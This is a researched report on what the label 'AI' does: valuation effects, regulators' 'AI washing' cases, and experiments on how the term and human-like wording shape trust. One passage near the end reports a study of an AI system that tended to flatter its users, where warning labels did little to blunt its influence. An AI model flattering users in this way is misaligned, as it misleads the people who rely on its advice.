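A start-up can raise more money without getting a higher price for its shares. Suppose one start-up raises $4 million by selling 20 per cent of its shares and another raises $6 million by selling 30 per cent. The second has raised 50 per cent more, but investors have valued both companies at $20 million. If investors paid extra for the AI label, the valuation would be higher, but the amount raised might not be. The funding could also lead to the label, if a large investment attracts publicity and a website then adds the company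 to its AI list.

In 2023, just after Nvidia's value reached $1 trillion, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz examined whether adding AI to a pitch or buying a ".ai" web address would raise a start-up's valuation. He compared US software companies with AI companies at the 75th percentile, the valuation that a quarter of companies exceed. Valuations were identical in the first two funding rounds, seed and series A. In the next round, series B, AI valuations surged twice in twelve years because of a few exceptional companies.

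These data are evidence against a general premium for AI at the time, and they suggest that the extra funding MMC found may have reflected a need for capital. But Tunguz compared companies by sector, not by web address, so the effect of a ".ai" domain remains unknown. AI companies have also changed a good deal since 2023, so a comparison today might give a different result. Li's comparison of talk with hiring is a stricter check on substance than MMC's reading of websites, but it covers only listed companies.

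### Holding the business fixed

Lamont suggests looking for "name confusion" to separate the effect of a company's name from the effect of its business. When quantum computing became fashionable in late 2024, shares also soared in several companies that had "quantum" in their names but did no quantum computing. Shares in Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey maker of industrial machinery, swung in 2025 and 2026 in response to news about the territory of Greenland. These companies had announced nothing, so new information about their profits cannot explain the price changes.

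This is the clearest evidence that a word alone can move a share price, but Lamont's examples do not include AI, and he chose them because their prices had moved. A fairer test would calculate abnormal returns for every company that had the word in its name before the boom began, including those whose share prices did not move. Even that test would show only that some investors were mistaken about what a company did. A different test would be needed to show whether investors who know the business still pay more because of the name.

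Companies selling shares to the public for the first time offer another comparison, because they are not changing their name or strategy at that moment. Fan, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Does a stock's name affect its abnormal return?*, scored the names of Chinese stocks for how informative, easy to process and lucky they were. Names affected abnormal returns both when companies changed them and when they first listed, and the effect was clearer at first listing. This makes it less likely that news accompanying a name change explains the whole effect. However, founders who choose good names may also run better companies.

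Researchers can also study what happens when investors learn that a company has less AI than they thought. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examines Chinese companies that the media or a regulator identified as exaggerating their use of AI. It compares their abnormal returns with those of other companies for eight quarters before and after they were first identified. If the price falls, investors had been paying for AI they believed the company had. The fall would be larger than the amount they had paid for it, because exposure also damages trust in the managers and may lead to fines.

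Researchers could avoid most of these problems by asking professional investors to value the same business plan, randomly varying only whether it includes the word "AI". However, people may be more careful with a hypothetical investment than they are in a boom.

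## Legal action over false claims to use AI

A company that attracts investors or customers by falsely claiming to use AI may have cheated them. Lawyers call such claims "AI washing", after "greenwashing", which means exaggerating what a company does for the environment, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*. US authorities have brought AI-washing cases mainly under laws that Congress passed between 1914 and 1940. These laws do not define AI, but the authorities do not need a definition, because they only have to show that a company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to the people who relied on it.

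### What regulators have to prove

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers. Both look for false or misleading statements that are material, meaning they would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to invest or buy. The FTC can also act when a company lacked adequate evidence for a claim, even if nobody has shown the claim is false.

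Criminal prosecutors have to prove more than the SEC does. To convict someone of fraud, they must show beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended to deceive. Shareholders who sue for damages must show that the false statement caused their losses, which the SEC does not have to do.

Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, was penalized for falsely claiming to use AI. From 2019 to 2023, it said in official filings, in a press release and on its website that it used clients' data to "make our artificial intelligence smarter" and so find promising companies before other investors did. According to O'Melveny, Delphia admitted during an SEC examination in 2021 that it had no such algorithm. It corrected some of its disclosures but then made the claim again, including in a 2022 press release.

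The statement was therefore specific, and Delphia itself had supplied the evidence that it was false. It was also plausibly material, since people choose an investment adviser partly for how it picks investments. In March 2024, the SEC found that Delphia had violated the Marketing Rule, which bars registered advisers from publishing advertisements that contain an untrue statement of material fact (SEC, 2024). Delphia accepted a censure, a cease-and-desist order and a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not have to decide what counts as AI, because the false claim was about a specific use of client data.

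On the same day, Global Predictions of San Francisco agreed to pay $175,000. It had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and had misrepresented its forecasts as AI-driven. This is closer to a penalty for using the name, but the SEC also objected to other things, including the firm's false claim to offer a tax service.

### Human workers behind the software

In April 2025 the SEC and the Department of Justice brought charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. According to Holland & Knight (2025), these were the authorities' first AI-washing cases under the Trump administration, so enforcement continued after the change of government.

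Nate's users could buy something from any online shop with one tap, and the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and pay. Saniger told investors that it did this "without human intervention", apart from a few unusual cases. The Department of Justice alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the share of purchases the app completed automatically was "effectively zero percent", and that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines were completing them by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the internal figures and told employees that they were a trade secret.

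Prosecutors say Saniger raised more than $40 million, while the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* puts the amount at more than $42 million. The indictment contains one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors would have to prove these accusations at trial.

Nate had acquired some AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, so Saniger could perhaps have defended the bare statement that Nate "uses AI". His claims about human involvement would have been much harder to defend. If he had called the app "automated" and never mentioned AI, the same figures would still have shown the claim to be false.

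Presto Automation sold a working voice-ordering system to drive-through restaurants. The SEC charged the company in January 2025, in what StoneTurn's *Next Generation Compliance* calls the first AI-washing action against a public company. Presto had not disclosed that another company owned and operated the speech recognition, or that the system needed significant human help.

SEC officials have played down the novelty of these cases. In June 2024 the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, in the first AI-washing case it took to court without a settlement. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the SEC's enforcement director called the scheme an "old school" fraud with new buzzwords. The law firm Quinn Emanuel compares the AI cases with the SEC's 2018 action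 against Theranos, the blood-testing company, and concludes that the agency "is not writing new law".

### The FTC's cases

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against businesses that promised people an income with the help of AI, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Announces Operation AI Comply to Address AI-Related Deception* (2024). Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* quotes FTC staff describing these three as "oldies but not-so-goodies". Sellers of such schemes have always promised easy money, and these businesses said it would come from AI.

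DoNotPay's alleged deception was less crude, because its product existed. The company had promised that its chatbot could provide legal services with the expertise of a human lawyer. According to EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024), the FTC accused it of not testing this claim. The case concerned the quality of the advice rather than whether a chatbot is AI. Similarly, in 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, whose tool for detecting AI-written text was supposedly 98 per cent accurate. The website State of AI gives the actual figure as 53 per cent, little better than tossing a coin.

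In May 2026 the FTC announced settlements with Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms over a service called Active Listening. The firms had told small businesses that AI could listen to conversations through people's smart devices to target local advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The firms also claimed that consumers had agreed to the listening by accepting apps' terms of service. If the service had worked as advertised, it would have been illegal for lack of proper consent.

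The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, for the benefit of Cox's customers. The orders forbid the firms from misrepresenting the features of their marketing services, their use of voice data, and how precisely they can target a location. AI is not on this list, although the FTC had described the service as supposedly "AI-powered".

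### The Rytr order

The fifth Operation AI Comply case was against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In December 2024 the FTC banned the company from offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC withdrew the ban on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's consent. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had told it to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

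The commissioners concluded in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that Rytr had not broken the law. Nobody had alleged that a customer had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of one, and the tool had legitimate uses, such as writing a first draft. Andrew Ferguson, who opposed the case in 2024 and later became chairman, had argued that the reasoning behind the case would also condemn anyone who makes pencils or printers.

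The FTC continued to police AI washing after the withdrawal, reaching the Cox settlements five months later. It had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its software could do. In the withdrawal document, it promised to keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about their AI's capabilities, and cited DoNotPay as an example. In the Cox case, the FTC reused a legal theory that had failed against Rytr, under which a company is liable for giving others the means to deceive. Unlike Rytr, Cox's two partners had allegedly supplied the misleading sales material themselves.

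### New cases in 2026 and shareholder suits

Several of the SEC's recent cases involve companies with "AI" in their names but have little to do with whether those companies used AI. In June 2026 the agency won a default judgment against an organisation called AI Financial Education Foundation for misstatements in an official form, according to the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026). In August it filed settled charges against a start-up called GenesisAI and its founder. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes alleged misrepresentations about projected revenue, the company's valuation and customer demand.

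One suit involving false claims about AI concerned a supposed AI platform for trading cryptocurrency. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports the SEC's allegation that the operators impersonated real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. The AI trading signals they advertised never existed, but apparently little else about the business was real either, so the claim to use AI was only one of many false claims.

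In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said staff were examining what AI companies tell investors. His main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information", according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that his staff are looking for frauds that use AI to fool people on social media and for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

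Shareholders can also sue companies, usually as a group in a class action. Corporate Compliance Insights gives the example of Opendoor, a property company whose investors sued over its supposedly AI-based technology. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts between five and eight AI-related suits a year from 2020 to 2023, then 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026.

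Cornerstone points out that this pace would produce 30 suits in the full year. That may be too high, because filings slowed in the second half of 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that by the middle of that year, AI-related suits had nearly equalled the total for all of 2024, but the full-year total was only one higher than in 2024.

The counts are also a poor measure of AI washing because Cornerstone Research includes suits over undisclosed risks of AI and over the equipment AI needs. Six of the 15 suits in early 2026 concerned only data centres or hardware. A company accused of misleading investors about its electricity supply could be counted even if nobody doubted that it used AI.

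The 15 suits made up 13 per cent of the main types of class action but accounted for $385 billion, or 73 per cent, of the fall in market value that Cornerstone associates with such actions. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026), Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School attributes such imbalances to "a small number of high-impact matters". The $385 billion includes the effect of any other news that reached the market at the same time, and few of these suits ever reach a jury, so the figure is not an estimate of what false claims cost investors.

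### When "we use AI" is true

In February 2023, FTC staff wrote in *Keep your AI claims in check* that AI is "an ambiguous term with many possible definitions" and certainly "a marketing term". They warned that FTC technologists could look inside a product to see whether it contained any AI, and that using an AI tool to develop a product does not put AI in the product.

This guidance rules out some claims, but many others remain hard to challenge. Suppose a company advertises "AI-powered" accounting software whose only AI is a small program that learns from past examples how to sort receipts. The program uses machine learning, so the claim is literally true, even if customers imagine something far more capable. If the company used a simpler program that followed ten hand-written rules, it could still point out that researchers have called rule-based programs AI since the 1950s.

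A bare claim to use AI can easily be material to investors, but it is difficult to prove false. Some companies' share prices have jumped after they announced an AI name or strategy, so a regulator could plausibly argue that investors care about the label. To prove that a company does not use AI at all, however, the regulator needs a definition of the term that the company cannot reasonably dispute. Proving this is much easier when the company has none of the software it described, as at Delphia, than when it has a little.

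Regulators can sometimes avoid the problem by asking what the label implies. Companies often defend vague boasts as "puffery", praise that no reasonable buyer takes literally, such as "the best coffee in town". *FTC warns to keep your AI claims in check*, by the law firm Cooley, concludes that the FTC does not accept this defence when "artificial intelligence" implies a particular benefit, such as better performance than a product without AI. The company then needs evidence of the benefit. The FTC has less to test when an advertisement says "AI-powered" and promises nothing else.

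The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed a different solution in December 2025. As EconoTimes reports, it recommended that companies define what they mean by AI when they report to investors. Regulators could then compare a company's claims with its own definition. Companies could still choose very broad definitions, but investors would be able to see them. The recommendation is not binding on companies.

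### Whether enforcement discourages exaggeration

Supporters of enforcement argue that it protects honest companies as well as customers. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in 2024 that there was "no AI exemption" from existing law and that the agency's cases gave honest businesses a fair chance, according to Orrick's *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024). Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney in the Nate case, similarly told investors that false claims take money away from legitimate start-ups and make investors sceptical of real breakthroughs.

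There is some evidence that companies' lawyers are paying attention. Two days after the FTC announced its 2024 cases, the law firm Arnold & Porter published *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), in which it asked clients whether they were ready. But law firms profit from such warnings, and a warning does not show that anyone changed an advertisement.

The penalties may be too small to deter false claims. A company that cares only about money will be deterred if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size exceeds what the false claim earns. With a one-in-ten chance of Delphia's $225,000 penalty, the expected cost is $22,500, which many exaggerations could earn back. Legal fees and lost clients add to the cost, and the prospect of prison probably matters more to a founder than any of these. But prosecutors are likely to reserve criminal charges for cases like Nate's, where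 they believe they can prove a deliberate lie.

Most of the cases so far support the view that enforcement mainly catches crude deception. Delphia had admitted that its algorithm did not exist, Cox was allegedly reselling email lists, and three of the first five FTC cases were familiar get-rich schemes. The main exceptions are DoNotPay and Presto, which had real products but allegedly overstated what they could do. Exaggeration was probably much more common than the number of cases suggests, judging by how often Li found companies talking about developing AI without hiring anyone to do it. Not all of this talk was unlawful, and it came before the first SEC cases, so it cannot show whether enforcement has worked.

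Enforcement may also change how companies exaggerate more than how often they do it. A cautious lawyer would tell a client to delete specific claims such as "98 per cent accurate" or "without human intervention" but could safely leave "AI-powered". Customers would then see fewer outright lies but also learn less about the product. Investors may discourage vague claims better than regulators do, since Basnet and colleagues found that the market penalised companies whose statements about AI were vague.

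## Experiments on the word itself

Regulators who punish false claims to use AI assume that such claims matter to the people who hear them. Survey experiments can test whether the name alone has an effect by randomly giving people different wordings. Few of these experiments vary the name "artificial intelligence". Many vary verbs that make AI sound human, such as "decide", or compare AI with a human, and readers can easily mistake their results for an effect of the name.

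### What critics and defenders believe

Critics of the name believe it makes people overrate machines. In 2022 Emily Tucker, executive director of the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced that the centre would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) traces this decision to a fear that the public would think the technologies more capable than they are. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects that the term makes AI seem like a single, self-evident thing.

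Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote a book together in 2025, call AI a "con". Bender's explanation is that people understand language by imagining what the speaker meant, so when a machine produces fluent text, they imagine a mind that is not there. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room while she typed to his chatbot ELIZA. Bender also argues that because chatbots now share the name "AI" with many unrelated products, salespeople can use the chatbots' credibility to sell the rest. Only this second part of the explanation depends on the name, since ELIZA's replies were enough to impress the secretary.

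Some critics also object to the verbs used to describe software. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, which Bender wrote with Nanna Inie in January 2026, argues that human-like language oversells systems and encourages misplaced trust. It cites Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint, made eight years before he warned of an AI winter, that a researcher who labels part of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* adds that companies have a commercial motive to use such terms, because they can market ordinary data processing as autonomous intelligence.

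Defenders answer that "artificial intelligence" is an established name and that its literal meaning does not mislead the people who use it, just as nobody who talks about a computer virus thinks it is alive. Replacing the name with a plainer description may also make a text harder to follow. When Inie and colleagues described products without human-like language, a few participants did not recognise the products as the kind of technology being studied.

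Chacon (2024) offers a different defence in *The end of algorithm aversion*, a short opinion piece. He thinks human-like terms such as "artificial intelligence" can reduce algorithm aversion, which is people's reluctance to rely on algorithms even when these are more accurate than human judgement. Critics also say the word makes people more accepting, but Chacon welcomes this effect because he thinks people trust good algorithms too little.

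Chacon and the critics both assume that the word makes a system seem more capable or more appealing, and that this impression makes people trust it more. An experiment could confirm the first assumption and contradict the second.

### Ten terms without a description

The most direct test is *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022), which reports two online studies of native English speakers, most of them in Britain. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms that researchers had used for software that makes or supports decisions, and learned nothing else about the system. They then rated statements about it, such as "has great potential" or "has intentions", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the six properties these statements covered.

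| Term | Competence | Complexity | Controllability | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.23 | 3.25 | 4.22 | 1.65 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 |
| Technical system | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.78 | 1.74 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.82 | 3.93 | 1.90 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 3.19 | 3.64 | 1.82 |
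| Machine learning | 3.69 | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.09 |
| Decision support system | 3.45 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.33 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.68 | 3.43 | 1.93 |

"Artificial intelligence" sounded more competent than most of the technical terms. It scored 0.57 points higher than "sophisticated statistical model", or about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large for a change of wording. It scored about half a standard deviation higher than "algorithm". But "computer" and "computer program" scored at least as high as "artificial intelligence", so a company that replaced "AI" with "computer program" might not lower anyone's expectations.

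Participants thought AI was significantly more complex than a computer, an automated system or a decision support system. They also thought it was harder to control than a computer, a computer program or, surprisingly, a robot.

AI scored highest for human-likeness, as the critics would expect. However, its score of 2.39 was below the midpoint of the scale, so on average people disagreed that AI has a mind of its own, intentions or feelings. This supports the defenders, at least for people who stop to answer the question.

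The choice of term accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of competence, 14 per cent for controllability and human-likeness, and 11 per cent for complexity. It accounted for much more of the variation in the other two properties, familiarity (44 per cent) and tangibility (36 per cent). These figures do not isolate the effect of wording, because people may have pictured a different machine for each term. Someone rating "computer" probably thought of a laptop, which really is more familiar and tangible than a statistical model.

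The same participants also judged whether the system would do 13 tasks better or worse than a human, and here the term made no significant difference. Average scores for the ten terms differed by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, while scores for the tasks differed by about 1.8. People expected machines to beat humans at predicting the weather and to do much worse at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led participants to treat every term as "not a human". If so, a person deciding between a doctor and a machine may pay little attention to the machine's name.

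### Fairness and trust at work

In their second study, Langer and colleagues gave 622 people a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, set in a factory, a system used records of past breakdowns to assign Chris a machine component to check. In the other, a system evaluated Chris's work at a customer service centre from the content and tone of recorded calls. Six groups read that the system decided without human intervention, and the only difference between these groups was which of six of the original terms described the system. A seventh group read that a human manager had decided. Everyone rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

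| Who or what decides | Fairness, evaluation | Trust, evaluation | Fairness, assignment | Trust, assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
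| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris's work, "artificial intelligence" received the lowest scores for both fairness and trust. People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" about 1.2 points more, or roughly one standard deviation. They also rated an "algorithm" significantly higher on both questions and a "robot" higher on trust. The differences from "automated system" and "computer program" were too small to rule out chance, so the results don't show that people distrust AI more than all other software.

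The name mattered much less when the system only assigned maintenance work. Fairness scores for the six terms ranged from 5.56 to 5.91 for this task, compared with 3.00 to 4.05 for evaluation. The "sophisticated statistical model" went from the most trusted of the six to the least. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people pay more attention to the name when they are already uneasy about using a machine for the job.

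Changing the task affected trust more than changing the name did. People who read about "artificial intelligence" trusted it about 2.5 points more to assign work than to evaluate work. That gap was twice the largest difference between any two names for the same task.

Answers to a set of seven questions, about whether the procedure was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal, did not differ significantly between "artificial intelligence" and the other terms. The fairness and trust results each come from a single question put to groups of 40 to 48 people. With so many comparisons, one or two of the weaker differences could be due to chance, but the gap in trust between "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" is much less likely to be.

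The two studies support the critics' first assumption and count against the second. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more competent than "sophisticated statistical model", but people trusted it less to judge an employee. People may even want to keep a machine away from personnel decisions because they believe it is powerful. But the studies had different participants, and nobody rated both the system's general competence and its work on Chris's case, so they cannot show that the same person expects more of AI and also distrusts it more.

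In the second study, Langer and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lee. Lee had used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot". With "algorithm", "automated system", "artificial intelligence" or "sophisticated statistical model", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. Researchers studying attitudes to similar software may therefore reach different conclusions only because they use different words for it.

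### Whether a name changes what people do

Langer and colleagues asked people how much they trusted a system but did not watch them use one. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, measured behaviour as well. In one study, 115 people chose between human advice and various kinds of AI system for predicting share prices and judging romantic attraction. In another, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to one of several terms and one of the tasks, and recorded how far they followed the advice. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

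weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first predicts a share price of $100, receives advice of $140 and settles on $110 gives the advice a weight of 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

Participants followed advice about both share prices and attraction more when it was labelled as coming from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot". This is good evidence that a name can affect what people do with identical advice. It is less useful for judging the effect of the term "AI", because the main comparison was between two other words. Many people have also used chatbots that make mistakes, so they may have had good reason to doubt one that predicts share prices.

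The result fits poorly with Chacon's 2024 opinion piece, which predicted that more human-like terms would make people more accepting. A chatbot, which holds conversations, seems more human-like than an algorithm. Chacon's evidence was a year of posts on X. He subtracted the percentage of negative posts from the percentage of positive ones and got 42 for "artificial intelligence", 54 for "machine learning", 15 for "algorithm" and 6 for "chatbot".

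Those posts may have been about different things. People who write about "the algorithm" are often complaining about what a social media site shows them, while many who write about "machine learning" work in the field. The scores reflect how people talk about each subject, so they do not show that calling an algorithm AI would turn a complaint about it into praise.

### Products advertised as using AI

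Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024), in *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of “Artificial Intelligence (AI)” technology*, found that the term "AI" puts customers off, although companies use it in advertisements expecting to attract them. The researchers surveyed more than 1,000 American adults about eight categories of products and services. According to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), one experiment showed two groups descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the term was less willing to buy the television.

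The researchers attribute this to lower "emotional trust". The effect was stronger for purchases people consider risky, such as medical devices, financial services and expensive electronics. Similarly, in Langer and colleagues' second study, the name mattered more when a machine judged someone's work than when it assigned maintenance jobs.

The television experiment changes only one term, but that term also describes a feature. A buyer who reads that a television uses artificial intelligence may wonder whether it records conversations or will need updates, which a buyer who doesn't see the term has no reason to consider. To separate the effect of the name from that of the feature, the experiment would have to tell both groups that the television adjusts its picture by learning from what they watch, and call this "AI" for only one group. Participants also only stated their intentions, whereas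 shoppers comparing real televisions have to consider price and screen size.

The finding weakens the claim that "AI" reliably sells products, but it does not prove that advertisers are wrong to use the word. They may be addressing investors as much as customers, or a minority of enthusiasts who buy new devices first. An average over all respondents can hide how those enthusiasts respond.

### Human-like and plain descriptions

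Bender also worked with Inie on a study that tested part of the critics' argument and found little support for it. Inie and colleagues invented 16 products, including an automated legal adviser, a tutoring app and a self-driving vehicle, and wrote two short descriptions of each. One used human-like language, such as saying that the product knew, chose or told users things. The other described the same functions without such language. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, one described in human-like language and the other plainly, and chose which product in each pair they would trust more.

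People chose the human-like version in 51.0 per cent of cases when thinking of themselves as users and in 50.9 per cent when judging which product would give its users better results. Neither figure differs significantly from the 50 per cent expected if the wording had no effect.

The wording did seem to matter for some products. In the first of two rounds, people preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants but plain descriptions of drones. The researchers then changed the kind of human-like language used for each product. When choosing for themselves, people significantly preferred the human-like version in both rounds only for personal assistants. That preference was small each time, and with so many products tested, a few such results could be due to chance.

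Participants' comments suggest that they were thinking mainly about what could go wrong. Some trusted neither product and picked the one that would do less damage if it failed. One was more comfortable with AI transporting goods than transporting people. The design forced participants to choose one product, so it could not detect whether the wording raised or lowered their trust in both.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided this problem by asking people their views before and after reading a text. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems. The human-like version of one article states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version states that nobody understands "the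 mechanisms behind them". The final sample was 815 people, including a separate group that read warnings about AI.

Hou and colleagues compared 13 measures of opinion, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 3 in favour of "no effect" means the results were three times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can give evidence that an effect is absent or very small.

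For the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no difference on seven measures and was inconclusive on five. The remaining measure gave weak evidence that the wording changed whether people expected AI to match human teachers. The warnings did change some opinions, so what participants read could affect their views.

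Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over years of reading, and that a single session cannot show this. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Dorsch and Deroy on AI in cars, in which calling the system "trustworthy" or "reliable" made no overall difference to people's judgements.

These experiments are evidence against the critics' complaint about verbs, but they provide much less evidence about the name "AI". Hou and colleagues' plain article still referred to "today's AI boom", and several of Inie and colleagues' products had "AI" in their names, such as DermAI Scan. If the name had already given people an exaggerated idea of the technology, both groups of participants would have shared it, and changing the verbs would not have revealed it.

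### Comparisons between AI and people

The best-known experiment on attitudes to AI art, *AI-generated vs. human artworks* (Ragot, Martin and Cojean, 2020), does not isolate the effect of the word. The researchers asked 565 people to rate paintings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning, and told half of them that AI had made the paintings and the other half that human artists had. Both groups saw the same 40 landscapes and portraits, which included works by Claude Monet and Piet Mondrian as well as computer-generated pictures.

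In a study at the French research institute b&lt;&gt;com, people who believed that the artists were human gave significantly higher ratings on all four measures and estimated that the paintings were worth three times as much, according to the institute's *There is a preference bias for human-made artwork*. The institute calls this an unconscious bias. But the participants knew what they had been told about the artist, and many people consciously value a painting because a person made it.

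The study cannot show that the label "AI" itself lowers the value of art, because it had no group that was told the art was "made by a computer program", which might have lowered it just as much. Hedrih (2023), in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, describes four later experiments with similar results, in which the effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. This suggests that people were reacting more to the absence of a human artist than to the term "AI".

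*Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred images from the program DALL·E 2 to human works when asked to choose between them, so the pictures themselves were probably not the problem.

Labels on other kinds of work raise the same difficulty. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of British adults thought content less accurate when a label disclosed that AI had helped produce it. Hollenbeck, in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, describes a similar loss of trust in hotels and restaurants. In both cases, people learn from the label that a machine has done something they might have expected a person to do. Collins and Jones (2023) likewise varied whether an institution used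 AI, which changes the institution's conduct as well as its vocabulary.

Explanations can also make the effect of the name harder to measure. In a survey by the research firm Barna, the share of people who found AI "concerning" fell from 51 to 42 per cent after an explanation. Some of the initial concern may have come from not knowing what the word covers. But the explanation also gave people new facts and may have reassured them by its tone, so the nine-point fall does not measure how much the name had worried them.

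### Before and after ChatGPT

Langer and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when participants found "artificial intelligence" much less familiar than "computer program" (average scores of 2.98 and 3.80). The term may now bring to mind a chatbot that people have used, with its particular strengths and mistakes, rather than something from a film. This could have raised or lowered the ratings for competence and human-likeness, but none of the newer experiments repeats the ten-term comparison.

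The later experiments on advice and on product descriptions confirm that names can still matter. It is unknown whether "AI" still sounds more competent than "statistical model" but is trusted less.

The word "AI" seems to add little when people already know what they are dealing with. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. A label that only disclosed that the system was AI, which users probably already knew, had no detectable effect compared with no label. Labels that warned of the flattery, which users might not have noticed, lowered trust slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but did little to make people less susceptible to the system's advice.

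This agrees with Langer and colleagues' expectation that names matter most when people know little else about a system. In their study of work decisions, participants had only a few sentences of information, and changing the name moved trust by as much as one standard deviation. In many real decisions, people have no more information than that. A job applicant may learn only that "AI" will assess the interview, and a customer may see only the word on a box.

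## Experiments on how the risks are described

Other experiments keep the word "AI" and vary what people read about its dangers. Social scientists call this framing, or presenting the same subject with a different emphasis, such as distant catastrophe or present harm. Most of these experiments find that a warning makes people somewhat more worried about the danger it describes, but it less often changes what they want the government to do.

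### Opinion in late 2026

Americans are already worried about AI, so new warnings add to a high level of concern. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said "too fast".

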